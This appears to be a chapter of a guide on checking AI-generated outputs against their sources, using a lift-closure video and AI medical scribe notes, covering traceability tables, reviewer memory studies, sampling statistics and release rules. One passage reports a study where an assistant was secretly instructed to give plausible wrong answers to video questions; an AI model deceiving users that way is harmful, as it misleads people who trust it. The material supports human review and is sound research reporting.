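Credentials can still support the narrower claim that a picture came from a camera, which matters when viewers might take a generated image for a photograph. The building manager has to confirm whether the photograph shows Dock 2.

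### A traceability table for the lift video

The traceability table below collects these links for the corrected lift video, which shows the loading bay throughout the sentence about deliveries. The claim numbers come from the list made before the conversion.

| Seconds | What the viewer sees or hears | Claim | Source sentence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | Narration and caption: the closure and its dates | 1, 2, 3 | "The lift in Building B will be closed from Monday 9 March to Thursday 12 March." | Supported |
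| 15–25 | Narration and caption: firefighters may use the lift | 4 | "Firefighters can still use it." | Supported; "it" is the lift in the previous sentence |
| 25–35 | Narration and caption: the people affected | 5 | "The closure affects about 40 people on floors 4 to 6." | Supported |
| 35–45 | Narration: Dock 2, not reception | 6, 7 | "Please send deliveries to Dock 2, not to reception." | Supported; the caption omits claim 7 |
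| 45–60 | Narration and caption: possible reopening on Friday 13 March | 8 | "The contractor expects to reopen the lift on Friday but can't promise it." | Supported; the date follows from the first sentence |
| 0–25 | Photograph: closed lift doors | None | None | Forced detail: harmless |
| 25–35 | Photograph: a stairwell | None | None | Forced detail: harmless |
| 35–45 | Photograph: a loading bay | None | None | Unconfirmed: the manager must verify that this is Dock 2 |
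| 45–60 | Photograph: people walking into the lift | None | None | Forced detail: check that no tenant is recognisable |
| 0–60 | The narrator's voice | None | None | Forced detail: check that it doesn't sound alarming |

The status column shows what still needs attention, and checking the claim column for each number from 1 to 8 shows whether anything is missing. The loading bay needs its own row because couriers will take the photograph as a claim about where to go, but the email doesn't describe Dock 2. That claim needs support from another source.

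A model can draft the table, and a program can then confirm that every quoted sentence appears word for word in the email, that every claim number is present, and that the time spans cover the whole video. A person still has to judge whether each sentence supports its claim and whether a forced detail is harmless.

The table also has to stay up to date. *ReqGenX* (2026), a system for software requirements, gives each generated item a permanent identifier that links it to its source statement, section and document. With permanent identifiers, a claim keeps its number when an edit moves it from second 35 to second 50. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) recommends recording the review status, time and version of every item, because a value that an AI model produced doesn't have the same authority as a sentence that a radiologist approved. For the lift video, the table should record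 who set each status and for which version, and any edit to a shot should reset its status to "unchecked".

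## Human review and the decision to release

A traceability table records who approved each claim, but the approval means little if that person never compared the claim with the source. Many organisations rely on a final human check, often by someone who already knows the material, such as the doctor who saw the patient or the manager who wrote the email. These reviewers may be tempted to work from memory, and recent experiments suggest that they will miss many errors if they do.

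### Why memory is a poor source

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) first tested how well AI systems summarise a simple event. They used two 25-second animated clips in which a red car reaches a junction, turns right and hits a pedestrian. The only important difference is that one clip shows a stop sign and the other a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised each clip five times. The instructions asked for at least 300 words of neutral fact, with no speculation.

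SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that 19 of 20 AI summaries left out a car's collision with a pedestrian. Every summary had between 7 and 21 mistakes, and 60 percent added things that weren't in the clip, such as extra pedestrians or vehicles. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6 percent of the 19 central details the researchers had listed in advance. The test used only two clips and one prompt, so it can't give a general error rate, and stronger models now exist. But a reviewer checking against a list of claims that included "the car hits the pedestrian" would have rejected 19 of these summaries within seconds.

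The second part of the study tested how a wrong summary affects people who have seen the event. Participants watched one of the clips, and 24 to 48 hours later they read a summary of it and answered 12 two-choice questions about what they had seen. Some summaries had the right road sign and some had the wrong one. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports 331 participants. Khusainov's Russian account of the study, *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (2026), explains that 360 people started, 331 finished both sessions, and the analysis covers the 328 who also passed an attention check.

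| Summary | Participants who chose the right sign (percent) |
|---|---|
| Right sign | 83.6 |
| Wrong sign | 44.8 |
| Wrong sign, participants told that AI wrote the summary | 46.3 |
| Wrong sign, participants told that a person wrote it | 43.4 |

Participants otherwise remembered the clip well. On average they answered 91.4 percent of the other 11 questions correctly, and 96.6 percent knew the accident happened in daylight, which the summary didn't mention. Believing that AI wrote the summary made no significant difference.

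The researchers edited the wrong sign into one of ChatGPT's better summaries so that both groups would read nearly the same text. The experiment doesn't show how often spontaneous AI errors mislead people, or whether a summary could make someone forget a collision as easily as a road sign. Some participants may have missed the sign and relied on the summary for it. If so, the wrong summary didn't change their memory of the sign, and the correct one helped them answer a question they would otherwise have guessed. Whether an error changes a reviewer's memory or fills a gap in it hardly matters for review, because the reviewer would approve the error either way.

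The hedge in the lift email is the same kind of detail. A manager who wrote on Monday that the contractor "expects to reopen the lift on Friday" may read "the lift will reopen on Friday" in a script two days later and wrongly remember writing those words.

The timing of a review probably makes this worse, because a reviewer reads the draft immediately before deciding whether it is right. SmarterArticles describes experiments from 1978 in which Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed 1,242 people slides of a similar accident. Misleading information did more harm when people received it just before the memory test than straight after the event.

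### Warnings help less than the source

A common remedy is to label the output as AI-generated and tell reviewers to be sceptical. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,223 people. An advance warning lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article on their reasoning. A disclaimer had no effect either.

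People may also not notice that an AI summary is influencing them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants had both AI summaries and user reviews. The AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it as such. They were already sceptical of AI, so telling reviewers to be more sceptical may change little.

Checking against the source seems to work better. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception of a police incident*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report, which for some of them contained false information. The false reports impaired memory, but actively looking for errors in the report and watching the body-camera footage largely reduced the harm. The team's conference abstract, *Can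 Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), more cautiously describes the protection as partial. Reviewers should therefore do both, and a reviewer without access to the recording should not be the only check on its summary.

### Asking an AI assistant about the recording

To save time, a reviewer may ask an AI assistant what is in a long recording instead of watching it. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) measured what people gain and lose by doing this. In the study, 917 people each answered nine questions about videos of up to five minutes on the Louvre robbery, the Olympics and the Titan submersible.

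One group had only the videos. A second also had an assistant based on Gemini 3 Flash. A third had the same assistant for two rounds of questions, but in the last round the assistant had secret instructions to give plausible wrong answers. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, from the group without an assistant.

| Assistant | People who had watched the relevant part of the video | People who had not |
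|---|---|---|
| Normal | +3 to +7 | +27 to +35 |
| Deceptive | −5 to −9 | −29 to −32 |

On the longer videos, people who had the normal assistant and skipped the relevant part got about 85 percent of the answers right, almost matching the 86 percent for people who watched that part without an assistant. People who watched it with the assistant reached 93 percent. Access to an assistant also saved about 10 percent of the time on short videos and 25 percent on longer ones. Participants chose what to watch, so the more careful ones may be concentrated in some of these groups, but the assistant is clearly worth having for someone who would otherwise guess.

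The deceptive assistant is a worst case. It was right only 8 to 10 percent of the time, compared with 84 to 97 percent for the normal one. Among people who skipped the relevant part, the assistant would have to be deceptive on about half the questions before the losses cancelled out the gains.

A reviewer, though, is looking for a rare error in an output that is mostly right, and average accuracy is a poor measure of how well they can do that. When the deceptive assistant misled people who hadn't watched the relevant part, only about 20 percent of their answers were right, yet their average confidence was around 4.5 out of 5, about the same as in every other group. Two rounds of good answers had given them no reason to check, and a real assistant that is right nine times out of ten would have the same effect.

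Checking was also rare. People with an assistant answered 42 percent of the questions by asking it and watching none of the video, and they did this more often with each round. They asked the assistant and then checked its answer against the relevant part of the video in only 8 to 16 percent of cases, depending on the group. A reviewer can ask the assistant where something happens in the recording and then play that part, which keeps most of the time saved. If the passage isn't there, the reviewer has to search for it themselves before rejecting the claim.

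### A review procedure

The procedure below assumes that someone wrote a claim list before the conversion and marked which claims are vital.

1. Read or play the source before opening the output, then keep the two side by side. The reviewer should compare each claim with its passage even if they wrote the source themselves.
2. Check the vital claims first, while attention is fresh. If one of them is wrong or missing, send the output back without finishing the review, because the next version will need a full check anyway.
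3. Look for omissions by going down the claim list and marking where each claim appears in the output. A fluent output can seem complete, and the summaries that left out the collision ran to hundreds of words.
4. To catch additions, go through whatever remains in the output and find support for it in the source.
5. If the output has pictures, read its text once with the pictures hidden, since people in the *ViSIL* study often missed false text that came with genuine images.
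6. Give the output to a second reviewer who hasn't seen the source. They write down what they think the pictures claim and how serious or urgent the whole thing seems, and the first reviewer compares these notes with the source.
7. Record who checked which version, and what they did not check.

The second reviewer is needed because the first may know the subject too well to notice some errors. The building manager knows what Dock 2 looks like, so they may not notice that a misplaced photograph would mislead a courier. Similarly, someone who knows that the closure is routine may not notice that a narrator sounds alarmed.

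It also helps if at least one reviewer has no stake in the result. In the police-report experiment, false information had more influence on people who strongly identified with the police. For a similar reason, an employee might be a poor judge of a flattering summary of their own project.

If a model judge has also checked the output, reviewers should record their own verdicts before seeing the model's. Otherwise they may accept the model's verdict, much as the participants who asked an assistant accepted its answer.

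### How many claims to sample

A full review of every output may take too long when a company produces hundreds of them, so it may check a random sample of claims instead. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 claims and finds no errors. This doesn't mean the error rate is zero. If p is the true error rate, then:

Chance of finding no errors in n claims = (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95 percent confidence:

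p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If the true error rate were 3 percent, about one in 20 random samples of 100 claims would still contain no errors. When a check finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of claims checked gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate, at 95 percent confidence. Finding one error in 100 claims would raise that limit from 3 percent to about 4.7 percent.

| Error rate to rule out (percent) | Claims to check, with no errors found |
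|---|---|
| 5 | 59 |
| 3 | 99 |
| 1 | 299 |
| 0.1 | 2,995 |

Suppose the 100 claims came from a batch of 50 videos with 20 claims each. An error rate of 3 percent would mean about 30 wrong claims among the batch's 1,000. (The exact limit is 28, because the sample covers a tenth of the batch.) If the 30 errors are scattered at random, about 23 videos contain at least one. Almost half the videos could therefore contain errors even if the sample of 100 claims has none.

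The errors could also be concentrated in a few videos. Two videos made from the wrong document would contain 40 wrong claims between them. A reviewer who picks five videos and checks all 20 claims in each has an 81 percent chance of missing both. Checking two random claims from every video takes the same number of checks and would find both. Since some models lose most of their content in rare, sudden failures, spreading the sample over the whole batch is usually better.

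All of this assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If they notice only half, finding no errors in 100 claims rules out error rates above about 6 percent instead of 3. People who had read the wrong summary in Sim and colleagues' experiment chose the right sign less than half the time, so a reviewer who works from memory could easily be that unreliable. Planting known errors in a test batch gives an estimate of the share a reviewer notices.

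### Why one error can outweigh the rate

Like an unweighted support rate, an error rate doesn't reflect how serious each error is. If one of the 30 wrong claims is that firefighters can't use a lift, the rate is still 3 percent.

Random sampling is also bad at finding a single severe error. If reviewers check a random 100 of 1,000 claims, they have a 90 percent chance of missing an error that appears in only one claim. They can use the sample to estimate how common ordinary errors are, but not to show that the batch has no severe ones.

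Reviewers should check every vital claim and sample the rest. In a batch of 50 videos with 20 claims each, if 5 claims per video are vital, there are 250 vital claims to check. If each has a correct pointer to its source passage and takes 20 seconds to compare with that passage, checking them all takes under an hour and a half.

This check covers only the vital claims on the list. An invented allergy is dangerous but won't be on the list because it isn't in the source, so the reviewer also has to search every output for additions about subjects where an error could do serious harm. In the lift videos that means anything about fire safety, and in a medical note it includes drugs, doses and allergies.

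### Release rules for a notice and a medical record

The rule should be stricter when an error could do more harm or is less likely to be caught in time. The table applies this to an internal notice about the lift and to an AI scribe's draft note for a patient's record.

| Question | Internal notice | Medical record |
|---|---|---|
| Which source must be open? | The email | The recording and its transcript |
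| What does the reviewer check? | Every vital claim, and anything added that could change what people do | Every statement |
| Who approves it? | The manager, with a second person for pictures and tone | The clinician who saw the patient |
| Can it go out with a useful claim missing? | Yes, if it links to the email | No, unless the clinician decides that the claim doesn't belong in the note |
| What if the source is unclear? | Ask the contractor, or leave the detail out | Mark it as unclear and ask the patient |
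| What happens after an error? | Send a correction the same day | Correct the record, keep the earlier version, and tell anyone who may have acted on it |

The notice can follow a looser rule because its errors are easier to catch and don't last. Tenants can ask the manager or walk to the lift, and nobody will need the notice once the lift reopens. Leaving out the number of people affected does little harm. Delaying the notice until every useful claim is perfect could do more, because a notice that arrives after the closure has begun is useless.

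A medical note may stay in use for years. Other clinicians read it without having heard the conversation, and they may copy a wrong allergy into referrals and later notes, where the copies look like independent confirmation. The patient may never see the note. At the rate of potentially serious errors in Taylor's pilot, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get about one draft a day with such an error. Checking a random tenth of the notes would miss most of these errors, so sampling can help a hospital monitor the scribe but can't replace reviewing every note.

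Doctors may object that a full check uses up the time the scribe saved, and for some visits it will. Writing the note is usually quicker than replaying an entire 15-minute consultation. Linking each statement to a moment in the recording reduces the work, since the doctor can compare most of the note with the transcript and listen only to the drugs, doses, allergies, negations and anything unclear. A shorter note also has fewer statements to check. If the review still takes longer than writing the note by hand, the clinic has no good reason to use the scribe for that kind of visit.

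If a clinic does not keep the recording, the doctor should review the draft before seeing the next patient, and confirm drugs and allergies with the patient or against the existing record. This is a weaker safeguard than checking the recording, because the draft can alter the doctor's memory without the doctor noticing.

The type of document is only a rough guide to which rule applies. A notice that the building's only firefighting lift is out of service is an internal notice, but that claim still needs the stricter rule. The person who orders the conversion should ask what the worst plausible error would be and who would notice it before someone acted on it. If nobody would, a person has to check that claim against the source every time.
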